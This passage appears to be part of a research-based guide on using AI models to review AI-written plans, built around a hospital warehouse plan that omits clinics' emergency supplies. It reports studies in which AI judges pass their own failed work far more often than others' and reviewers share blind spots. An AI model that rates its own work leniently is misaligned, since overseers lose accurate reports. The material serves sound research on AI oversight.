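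The researchers suggest that one reason self-checking added so little is that some models had already checked their answers while writing them, which may leave little for a second check to catch. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with only 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Reasoning training also made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, but more useful as verifiers for other families.

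In 108 cross-family solver-verifier pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's text resembled their own. This supports choosing a reviewer that approaches problems differently, but the experiment didn't vary similarity independently of other factors. Some "cross-family" verifiers were also closely related to the solver. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 counted as separate families even though both come from Alibaba, and a base model counted as a different family from its own post-trained version.

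Verifiers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A completed Sudoku, for example, can be checked by looking at the rows, columns and boxes. Verifiers helped less with factual questions because they needed nearly the same knowledge as the solver. Checking the warehouse budget is like checking a Sudoku, but predicting which road will flood requires facts that both models may lack.

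### Disagreement as a warning sign

A second model can also provide a warning without writing a review. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer was to another. The second model reads the answer and gives a probability for each token, or piece of text, based on what came before. The score for an answer with T tokens is:

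surprise = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities)

If the second model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to an answer's two tokens, the score is 4. A higher score means the second model would have been less likely to write that answer.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73. The first model's own uncertainty reached only 0.59, because models are often confident when they are wrong. The second model didn't have to be much more capable. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's surprise identified errors by OLMo 7B, a model of the same size, with an AUROC of 0.90. This is some of the better evidence that a difference between models can help even without a large gap in capability.

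The advantage wasn't universal. On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B's surprise at its own answers gave an AUROC of 0.89, while Qwen's surprise at the same answers gave 0.77. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The method is also limited for plan review because it measures surprise only at what the text includes, so a warehouse plan that omits the clinics could contain nothing surprising.

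Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, tested a more elaborate check on medical images. Four models answered questions about X-rays and scans, and each also served as a verifier. The verifier answered reworded questions, chose between the original answer and a plausible alternative, and described the image without reference to the answer. A statistical model combined the results into a risk score. These are the AUROC values for detecting wrong answers:

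| Verifier | Its own answers | All four models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.712 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.689 |

All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse on their own answers than on the full set. They conclude that every model did worst on its own answers, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower on Gemini's answers (0.799) than on its own (0.801).

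The results further support the view that capability comes first. GPT-5.4 was the best verifier for every model's answers, including its own. On the full set, it led the other verifiers by 0.09 to 0.13, while the penalty for a model checking its own answers was 0.02 to 0.09. These ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some models' answers may be easier to check than others'. But a hospital that replaced GPT-5.4 with one of these other models just to get a reviewer from a different family would have got a worse review of GPT-5.4's answers.

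One example in the paper also shows that using a different model family doesn't always help. When asked which side of a brain was abnormal, three of the four models answered "right", but the lesion was on the patient's left. They gave the side of the image, and scans conventionally show the patient's left on the right. A manager who used any of those three models to check another would have seen them agree on the wrong side.

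### Favoring familiar work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own work too highly. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that it was related to how well models recognized their own text, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). In the 2024 study, a judge chose the better of two texts. A judge might favor its own text for good reason, since a strong model often writes the better answer.

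Pombal and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using pass-or-fail criteria that a computer could check, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a certain test. Twelve models served as both authors and judges. For each judge, the researchers counted how often it passed work that had actually failed:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

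A ratio of 1 means the judge is no easier on itself than on others. In the coding test, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 1 for the largest Gemma model and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. In the test of written instructions, most judges' ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The researchers also found favoritism toward other models in the judge's family, so switching to one of them doesn't reliably remove the bias.

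GPT-5's ratio could also be high because a strong programmer fails only in subtle ways that anyone might miss. The researchers tested this by comparing only work that the twelve judges found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio fell but remained between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, so difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the high ratio.

Results for medical answers were less consistent. Measured against the majority vote of five judges, GPT-5 favored its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100, while the Llama models were harsher on their own failures than on other models'. Bias was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals and communication than on those about accuracy. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own family's medical answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes each judge's own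 answer, so it doesn't show how much judges favor other models in their family.

### Leniency and blind spots

An AI reviewer may approve a bad plan because it is lenient toward familiar work or because it can't see the flaw. Reviewing the plan in a new conversation may reduce leniency, but it wouldn't help a reviewer that can't see the flaw. Khullar and colleagues found leniency in GPT-5, which gave a faulty patch a lower rating once the patch appeared in a new conversation.

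The self-preference ratio doesn't measure blind spots. A judge that passes every failed piece of work, whoever wrote it, has a ratio of 1, and a judge with a high ratio isn't necessarily worse than its rivals. A judge that passes 2% of unrelated models' failures and has a ratio of 20 passes 40% of its own. So does a judge that passes 50% of unrelated models' failures and has a ratio of 0.8. If the hospital had either model review plans that model had written, it would get the same protection.

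To tell whether a reviewer missed an omission because of familiarity or a blind spot, a manager can give it plans by different authors that all have the same omission. If it catches the missing road supply in a plan by a person or an unrelated model but not in its own plan, familiarity may be the cause. If it misses the omission in every plan, the cause is probably a blind spot.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures whether a judge's apparent preference for its own model family changes after accounting for how predictable each text is to the judge. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to a model's ability to recognize its own work, and to the length of the text, than to predictability. A reviewer may therefore favor its own plan for more than one reason, and rewriting the plan in a different style might not remove the bias.

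### What to withhold from the reviewer

The planner's reasoning is the safest information to withhold from the reviewer, at least at first. If the reasoning includes "Central storage has no effect on patient care," the reviewer may accept this and never ask about individual sites. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, AI reviewers that could see previous reviewers' conclusions only confirmed them. The pilot was small and unreviewed, but it gives some reason to let a reviewer list the problems it finds before it reads anyone else's list.

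A reviewer that hasn't seen the planner's reasoning may raise objections about an option that the planner rejected for good reasons, or about a problem that a separate contract already solves. The managers can show it the reasoning afterward and ask which objections still stand. They can keep the original list so that a finding stays on record even if the reasoning persuades the reviewer to drop it.

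Whether to show the reviewer the original request is harder to decide. The reviewer needs it to know what the plan is supposed to achieve and whether the plan violates an instruction. But seeing the request can also narrow the review. If the request is to reduce storage costs, the reviewer may spend its effort checking the savings.

Song tested the three outside models with and without the request. Withholding it raised F1 by 3.0 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these changes could be due to chance. The effect also varied widely by document type. For GPT-5.4, withholding the request lowered F1 from 37.2% to 29.8% on code but raised it from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. These results don't justify a general rule about withholding the request, but the hospital could reasonably ask for a first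 list without it and a second with it.

The managers should give the reviewer the facts, including the list of clinics, their emergency stocks and the roads that serve them, whether or not the planner had this information. In *PROVE*, the verifier described the image without seeing the proposed answer, which kept evidence separate from interpretation. Dropping this step lowered the overall AUROC from 0.821 to 0.797. A plan reviewer could similarly describe how medicine reaches each site before reading the case for the warehouse.

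### Choosing by conditional miss rate

The hospital group should choose the reviewer that overlooks the smallest share of the problems the planner missed, provided that staff can handle the false alarms. To measure this, the group can take earlier plans where staff, patients or later events revealed what the planner had overlooked, and have each candidate review them without seeing the list of misses.

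The test has to use the arrangement that the hospital will use in practice, so the managers should test a same-session reviewer on plans it has just produced. Testing it on another model's work could make same-session review look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own earlier work, but GPT-5 scored only 0.89 to 0.92 on the same kind of test with patches it had written itself. The managers should also run each candidate several times, since one lucky review can make a poor candidate look good.

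Suppose the group has 40 known misses. The fresh-session reviewer misses 28 of them (70%), and the cross-family reviewer misses 20 (50%). Of the misses that only one reviewer catches, the cross-family reviewer catches 12 and the fresh-session reviewer catches 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The cross-family reviewer is probably the better choice, but if it costs far more, the managers might want to collect more cases before signing a long contract.

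The list of cases will favor fresh-session review if the hospital has been using that method and most of the known misses come from those reviews. It will also leave out misses that nobody has noticed yet, so the measured rates may be too low for every candidate.

If a new hospital group has no record of its planner's misses, it can sensibly start with a reviewer from another model family, run in a new session and at least about as capable as the planner. If the only outside model available is a lightweight one, a new session with the planner's own model is probably better, and a more capable model from the planner's family is worth testing too. Same-session review takes little effort, so it can serve as a first check, but the managers shouldn't rely on it. Once real misses start to accumulate, the group should switch to whichever reviewer catches the most of them.

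## Combining several AI reviewers

If one AI reviewer misses half of what the planner missed, a hospital group might add more reviewers. How much they help depends on how the managers combine the reviews.

In a vote, every reviewer gives a verdict on the same question, such as whether the warehouse plan is safe to approve, and the majority decides, so the result is right only if most reviewers are. In pooling, every reviewer lists the problems it sees, and the managers consider every problem listed, even if only one reviewer noticed it.

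Suppose a plan omits 20 consequences and each of three reviewers finds 8 of them. All three find the same 3, another 3 are each found by exactly two reviewers, and 9 more are each found by only one. Pooling the lists gives 15 of the 20. Keeping only the consequences that at least two reviewers found gives 6, fewer than any reviewer found alone. Depending on how the lists were combined, a report could therefore conclude that adding two reviewers nearly doubled the number of omissions found or that it made the review worse.

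Much of the apparent conflict between studies of AI panels comes from whether they count the reviewers' votes or pool their findings. Kohli counted votes and found that a panel of nine AI judges was hardly better than its best member, if at all. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, pooled the findings of six models and found that together they caught many more errors than the best single model did.

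On Kohli's main dataset, the majority was right on 72% of the items, and at least one judge was right on 95%. The second figure overstates the benefit of pooling, because a lone right answer is useful only if someone can tell that it is right. The items also had only three possible answers, so nine judges guessing at random would have included a right one 97% of the time.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

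Kohli's judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and for RewardBench, the better of two AI responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
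|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average φ between two judges was 0.39, and the panel fell 22 percentage points short of what independent judges of the same quality would have achieved. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent, so a manager who saw nine approvals would probably expect a much lower error rate than the real one.

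Judges from different companies still made similar errors. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (φ = 0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each model family, the remaining seven were worth only 1.9 independent votes. Removing any one of six of the judges made the panel more accurate, and removing Gemini raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

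More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes helped little, and no weighting can correct an item that every judge gets wrong. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting the judges by how their errors correlated closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

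Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters slightly worse. The average φ rose to 0.46 and accuracy fell to 69.2%. Kohli suggests this happened because models that reason alike amplify the errors they share. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the correlation rose.

### Difficulty and the crowd's label

Judges will share errors if some items are hard for everyone, so Kohli tried to separate out the effect of difficulty. Kohli first sorted the items into three bands by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them. Within each band, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label, depending on which label was correct. The 94% prediction comes from simulating judges that voted independently at these rates. Allowing for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with ten bands instead of three.

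In a second test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items in the same difficulty band. This preserved the judge's error rate at each level of difficulty but broke any other link with the rest of the panel. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty as Kohli measured it accounts for little of the correlation. But human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard, and the share explained by difficulty doubled with finer bands. Some of the remaining correlation may still come from difficulty the bands didn't capture.

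A more basic objection is that an "error" in the three language datasets only means departing from the label that the most annotators chose. This affects the most striking result, the 51 items on which all nine judges were wrong. Of these, 36 came from the band with the most human disagreement. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label.

But the panel was also weak where people largely agreed. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, the nine judges were worth 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a crowd's majority, φ was 0.44. The judges were so accurate there that a few wrong labels could inflate that figure.

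Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, answered the objection more directly. They collected labels from 32 models on the same three language datasets. Measured against the majority label, the 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. Li and colleagues then compared the panel's mix of answers with the full human mix, so that a minority view no longer counted simply as a mistake. By this measure, the panel came as close to the human mix as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen annotators would have. The researchers estimate that adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise this to between 2.4 and 4.0. Scoring against the majority label therefore exaggerates the problem somewhat, but a very large panel still carries little information.

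### Why some juries do better

Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a jury of small, varied models could replace one large judge. According to Kohli, their panels did better on six datasets, but the comparison was with the average individual judge. A panel can beat its average member fairly easily because its members' quirks cancel out, but beating its best member is much harder.

*LLMs as a Jury* reports a more recent success. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing one. The first was to take the most common answer among the 12. The second was to have a single model score each solution from 0 to 10. The third was to have four models from different families solve the problem without seeing the 12 solutions or one another's work, and then to choose the solution that most of them supported.

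On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the jury chose the right answer 17 times, the most frequent answer was right 11 times, and the single model's scores led to the right answer 9 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the jury was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the most frequent answer, which isn't clearly worse, and 26.3% for the single model's scores.

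The jury succeeded partly because its baseline was easier to beat than Kohli's. It was compared with the most frequent answer from repeated runs of one model. Errors in those runs had a correlation of 0.68, so the most frequent answer mostly repeats that model's mistakes. Kohli's baseline was the best of nine judges, which someone could identify only by checking all nine against an answer key. The jury's members were not unusually independent, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than among Kohli's judges.

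*LLMs as a Jury* concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that took the median of several judges' scores didn't reliably beat the most accurate single judge either. A hospital group that knows from testing which of its reviewers is best may therefore gain nothing from a vote. If it hasn't tested them, a small jury at least reduces the risk of relying on a poor reviewer.

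The form of the answer matters too. If two of five models give the right number and the other three give three different wrong ones, the right answer wins with two votes. If the question is whether to approve a plan, the three wrong models all give the same wrong verdict and win 3 to 2. *LLMs as a Jury* puts this into a formula. Let s be the probability that a model that is wrong gives the most common wrong answer. For a jury of M models:

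P(all agree on that wrong answer) = P(all M are wrong) × s^M

When s is 0.5, four models agree on the same wrong answer in only one-sixteenth of the cases where all four are wrong. But a model can miss an omission in only one way, by not mentioning it, so s is 1 and the jury is unanimous whenever all four miss the closed road.

The results fit this explanation. When the four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on open-answer mathematics problems, but only 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where wrong models have at most ten options to choose from. The jury's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 46%, which is low for such models, so faults in the prompting or grading may account for some of the errors the models agreed on.

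Voting by a jury therefore seems better suited to a plan's cost estimates than to the question of whether to approve it.

### How much pooling finds

Nguyen and colleagues inserted errors into research papers from eight fields. The errors included altered equations, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experimental designs. In the main comparison, on 24 papers, the best set-up was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. This set-up found 71.6% of the errors, while six models running in the same system found 83.3% between them.

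The other five models found about 41% of the errors GPT-5.5 had missed, a substantial gain but far less than independent reviewers would have achieved. Individually, the six models found 72%, 68%, 56%, 53%, 45% and 33% of the errors. If their misses were unrelated, all six would have missed only 0.7% of the errors, but they missed 16.7%, about 24 times as many. This is probably partly because some errors are harder to find than others. The best set-up found 85% of the flaws in experiments but only 47% of the small changes to equations and numbers.

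Pooling just two reviews also finds fewer errors than it would if the reviewers' misses were unrelated. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors in Song's main comparison, compared with the roughly 96 expected in that case.

The Chicago result has some limits as a guide to plan review. Six models read each paper more times than one model does, so part of the gain may come from the extra readings. An AI model also wrote the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may find such errors unusually easy to notice. Most of the errors were false or faulty passages that a reviewer could point to. Pooling may help less with omissions, since the seven errors that every AI system missed in Litvak's psychology papers were all made by removing something.

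### The price of pooling

Pooling reviewers' comments collects their false alarms along with their good findings. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure what share of the comments in their benchmark were wrong, but they do report how many comments the models made on a separate set of machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 made about 19 per paper, and the six models together made about 77, including duplicates.

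They also ran a public version of OpenAIReview, whose users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge attributed 39% of the dislikes to false alarms and about another third to trivial points or unreasonable requests for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures show what annoyed the users who voted, not how often the system was wrong.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the gains and the false alarms together. AI auditors read short programs that had passed a set of visible tests. Some of the programs were defective and failed a second, hidden set. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading raised an objection serious enough to block it:

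| Readings pooled | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| 20 by models from three families | 48.2% | 36.0% |

The larger pool flagged 18 percentage points more of the defective programs and 20 points more of the correct ones. Among 1,000 programs, 100 of them defective, it would catch 18 more defects and raise 180 more false alarms. Some catches may also have been luck, because a defective program counted as caught even if the auditor objected to something other than the defect.

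People have to sort through all these findings. In an earlier experiment by Song, fresh-session reviews averaged 1.4 findings that matched a planted error and 3.1 that didn't, though some of the 3.1 may have been other real flaws. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that single models often reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), people took about 10 minutes to check one warning from a conventional bug-finding program, or 3 minutes with an AI model's explanation. At those rates, checking 77 comments would take roughly 13 hours without explanations or 4 hours with them. Objections to a hospital plan could take longer, since someone may have to phone a clinic to find out whether its road floods.

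Managers can shorten a long list more safely by merging duplicates and then requiring each finding to name something a person can check, such as the site affected, the day the problem would occur and the part of the plan that causes it. Keeping only the findings that two or more reviewers raised would turn pooling back into voting, and in the example with 20 omissions it would reduce the number caught from 15 to 6. Staff can start with the findings that would do the most harm if they were true.

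### Roles and personas

Giving one model several roles costs less than contracting with several suppliers. The hospital could run the planner's own model as a logistics manager, a pharmacist and a rural nurse, then pool the three lists. A role may change which questions the model generates, but it doesn't supply facts the model lacks, such as which road floods in spring.

Experiments with other changes to the prompt give little reason to count such reviewers as separate votes. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' answers more random, and each time the nine judges together were still worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the prompt style didn't remove shared errors either. When Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, some models changed their answers, but the new answers were usually more correlated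 with the rest of the panel's than random changes would have made them.

None of these experiments used personas, and Kohli acknowledges that personas could in principle make more of a difference. Until someone measures this for a particular model, treating five personas like five repeated answers is safer. *LLMs as a Jury* found an error correlation of 0.68 for repeated answers, which would make five of them equivalent to only 1.3 independent votes.

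Roles look more promising for pooling, where one new question can produce one new finding. Dong added one sentence to an auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. In a single reading, the auditor then flagged 25 of the 56 defective programs in a sample, up from 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, although that increase could be due to chance. The added sentence gave the auditor a task rather than a character, and similarly, "For each site, what happens on a day without a delivery?" is probably a better instruction than "You are an experienced rural nurse."

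Dong's study of faulty data suggests that pairing an AI reviewer with a checker that isn't a language model provides more variety. A program that applied rules from the data's documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were unrelated. The program flagged no clean items, and the auditor flagged 2.9% of them.

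The hospital could write a similar check that compares each site's emergency stock before and after the plan and lists every site that loses it. This would have found the rural clinics, but only because someone had thought to compare emergency stock.

### Discussion between reviewers

Reviewers can also discuss the plan before they report to the managers. This can spread a good finding, because once one reviewer mentions the closed road, another may work out which medicines would run short first. It can spread an error just as easily. If one reviewer confidently says the delivery contract covers bad weather, the others may drop their objections without checking the contract.

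It is not yet clear whether discussion between AI reviewers helps. In 2024, Du and colleagues proposed debate between models to improve their factual accuracy and reasoning. *LLMs as a Jury* lists debate among the methods whose advantage over one well-prompted model is still contested, and its own jurors worked separately. In the small pilot that Song describes, reviewers that saw earlier conclusions merely confirmed them.

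Discussion is especially risky for catching omissions if the reviewers have to reach a common view. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing that the clinics lose their supply. The chance that at least one notices is 83%. If the group then adopts the initial majority view, it keeps the finding only when three or more reviewers noticed it, which happens 16% of the time.

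Managers can avoid most of this loss by collecting every reviewer's list before discussion begins and recording any finding the reviewers later persuade each other to drop. During the discussion, the reviewers can add evidence to one another's findings and challenge the doubtful ones.

### When to stop adding reviewers

Adding more judges to a vote soon brings little benefit. Five of Kohli's judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. *RoPoLL* (2026) drew juries from a pool of 13 judges and found that the gains flattened at about three.

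After that, replacing some reviewers may help more than adding more. Li and colleagues started with juries of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements made the juries' errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The search compared thousands of juries, so part of this small gain may be luck.

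More independence doesn't guarantee better verdicts, either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* added five weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges. This doubled the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but three of the frontier judges alone reached 93.3%.

*LLMs as a Jury* also describes saving money by asking two models first and calling in the others only when those two disagree. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the full jury with an average of 2.2 models per problem instead of 4. It is a poor rule for finding omissions, because two reviewers that both overlook the clinics will not disagree about them.

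When reviewers' findings are pooled, no fixed number of reviewers makes sense. In Dong's experiment, the eighth reading by the same model still caught another 1.9% of the defective programs. The managers can run their reviewers on old plans with known omissions and record what each additional reviewer contributes and how long its findings take to sort. If a fourth reviewer adds 12 new findings and only one is real, staff spend about two hours sorting them at 10 minutes each. That time is well spent if the real finding is a clinic without adrenaline, but not if it is a minor scheduling problem.

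A plan can still have problems after reviewers stop finding new ones. A common way to estimate how many remain is to measure how much two reviewers' lists of problems overlap. If the lists are independent, the total number of problems is about the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the number they share. In Song's comparison, the two reviewers found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 102. Together they had found 85, so the estimate implies that about 17 remained. Song had planted 150 errors, so the actual number remaining was 65.

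The estimate is too low because errors that one reviewer finds are also easier for the other to find. Managers whose latest AI reviewers produce only repeats and false alarms should therefore stop adding similar ones, but they shouldn't treat the lack of new findings as approval of the plan. The next hour is better spent on a rule-based check, a question no reviewer has asked yet, or a call to someone who works at one of the clinics.

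## Looking for consequences the plan leaves out

AI planners seem to leave things out much more often than they get things wrong. *MA-Bench* (2026) graded operational plans by sixteen models against lists of points each plan should have settled. The plans failed on 54% of these points. In 60% of the failures the point was absent, and in fewer than 1% the plan contradicted its source material. The plans failed on 42% of the points that the source material stated outright and 67% of those that the models had to infer. The hospital's planner would have had to infer that the rural clinics lose their emergency supply.

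The breakdown is rough because it comes from a keyword search of an AI judge's explanations and leaves 28% of the failures unclassified. But the share of omissions varied by only 12 percentage points across the sixteen models, so choosing a different planner probably wouldn't remove the problem.

### Why omissions are hard to find

An omission leaves no sign in the plan, so the reviewer has to think of the missing consequence itself, relying almost entirely on what it learned in training. If it shares a base model with the planner, it is relying on the same knowledge the planner used when it left the consequence out. Shared training should therefore do more harm with omissions than with false statements. This is an inference, because the main experiments on omissions didn't compare related reviewers with unrelated ones.

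Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that even perfect judgment wouldn't be enough to find every consequence a plan leaves out. Suppose a reviewer could tell with certainty whether any consequence it named was real. It could cross out every false risk in the warehouse plan, but it would learn about the closed road only by asking about it. Until it did, all its answers would be the same as for a hospital group whose roads never close, so it couldn't certify that nothing was missing. Knowing how many consequences there are would help it notice that one was missing, but it would still have to work out what that consequence was.

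The researchers tested AI reviewers on answer keys that listed every word with a given meaning. They added two wrong words to some keys and removed two right ones from others. Two mid-sized Qwen models removed 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger Qwen model restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary words for each key that was already complete.

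GPT-5.1 did an easier version, in which it could see all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as whether a word contains a double letter. It caught 94% of the planted additions and 64% of the planted omissions, but it also added words to 54% of the lists that needed none. Its score for omissions was only 9 percentage points above that false-alarm rate, a gap that could be chance. Its score for additions was 30 points above the false-alarm rate for additions.

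A reviewer can propose many extra risks and still miss the ones the plan leaves out. Repeated rounds of review can also mislead managers. If each round mostly removes false statements, reviewers raise fewer objections and the plan becomes more accurate, but it still omits the same consequences.

### Experiments with deleted text

Litvak turned to deleting text from papers because the first set of planted errors was too easy for the AI systems. In the harder set, for example, Litvak removed the sentence in a psychology paper that explained how its main outcome was calculated. The best of the eleven review set-ups, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven that they all missed were deletions. If the set-ups' misses had been unrelated, the chance of any error escaping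 all eleven would have been under 2%. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors.

The experiment is small and covers only one field. An AI judge decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand, so a few wrong matches could change the count of seven. The paper also doesn't give the number of deletions among the 100 errors, so readers can't calculate what share of the deletions the systems caught. Nobody counted false alarms, although GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. No human reviewers read the altered papers. Litvak expects that a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing disclosures, but without a human comparison, the seven errors might be a blind spot of AI systems or might be hard for anyone to find.

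*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a much easier task. Each model saw both the original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best of the 14 models had an average F1 of 71.2%, and none scored above 40% on the code. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single gap in a long plan would be especially hard to find.

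Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates pieces of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text was deleted. When they put a visible marker at each gap, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. This fits their explanation but doesn't help with plan review, because someone would have to know where a gap was to mark it.

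These scores are a poor guide to current models, because in June 2026 the leaderboard on the project website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had the same 2025 models at the top. An ordinary program that compares two files could do the task perfectly, but the hospital has no original version of the plan that includes the clinics.

### Listing consequences before reading the plan

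A reviewer may do better if it first works out what the plan should contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on AI-written medical notes of doctor-patient conversations. They removed a fact from 293 notes and added or altered a fact in another 202. The AI reviewers could read the full conversation, so unlike a plan reviewer, they always had access to the missing fact.

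Eight ordinary review set-ups rated a note with added or altered content below its intact version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with omissions, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. On single notes, the best set-up that used scores flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones. Asking the reviewer to check for completeness, or having it vote eight times, did not produce a usable detector.

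People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted factual errors. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that omissions aren't always harder to find than false statements.

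Detection improved when the researchers split the review into two steps. A model first read only the conversation and listed the facts that mattered, about 39 per note. The reviewer then judged separately whether the note contained each fact. On held-out notes, this method ranked 79% of the omission pairs correctly, compared with 57% for a plain review. Giving the plain reviewer a similar list but still asking for one overall score raised its result only to 63%, so most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. More time to reason raised the plain review to 67%.

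Averaging the verdicts nearly hides a single omission, because intact notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes covered 92.9%. A rule that flagged any note missing a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging did at the same false-alarm rate. A plan that covers 37 of 38 consequences can still leave a clinic without adrenaline, so a hospital manager should likewise ask which consequence is missing.

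Even so, both methods missed most omissions in the full test set. The rule caught 24.6% of them with 2.7% false alarms, and a single long prompt with the same steps caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. On real notes from commercial products, the rule flagged 52% of the notes with known omissions and 22% of the notes that an earlier check had cleared. The long prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the flags on cleared notes may be correct, because the earlier check could have missed omissions too.

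Fox and colleagues built their test much as their reviewer works, by listing facts from the conversation, which could favor their method. A cruder version of the method with different prompts did about as well on the same notes, so the advantage probably doesn't come from the prompts. Fox works at Composo, and the test included the judge the team uses in production, but that judge also did badly on omissions.

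The hospital's closest substitute for the conversation is a description of the situation. The managers could give a second system the goal, the proposed switch to a central warehouse, and a list of sites with their emergency stocks and roads, but not the plan itself. The system would list what could interrupt each site's supply and what the site would use instead. With the list of sites, it has a good chance of noticing the loss of the emergency supply. If it receives only the instruction to cut storage costs, it may well produce the same headings as the planner, especially if both have the same base model.

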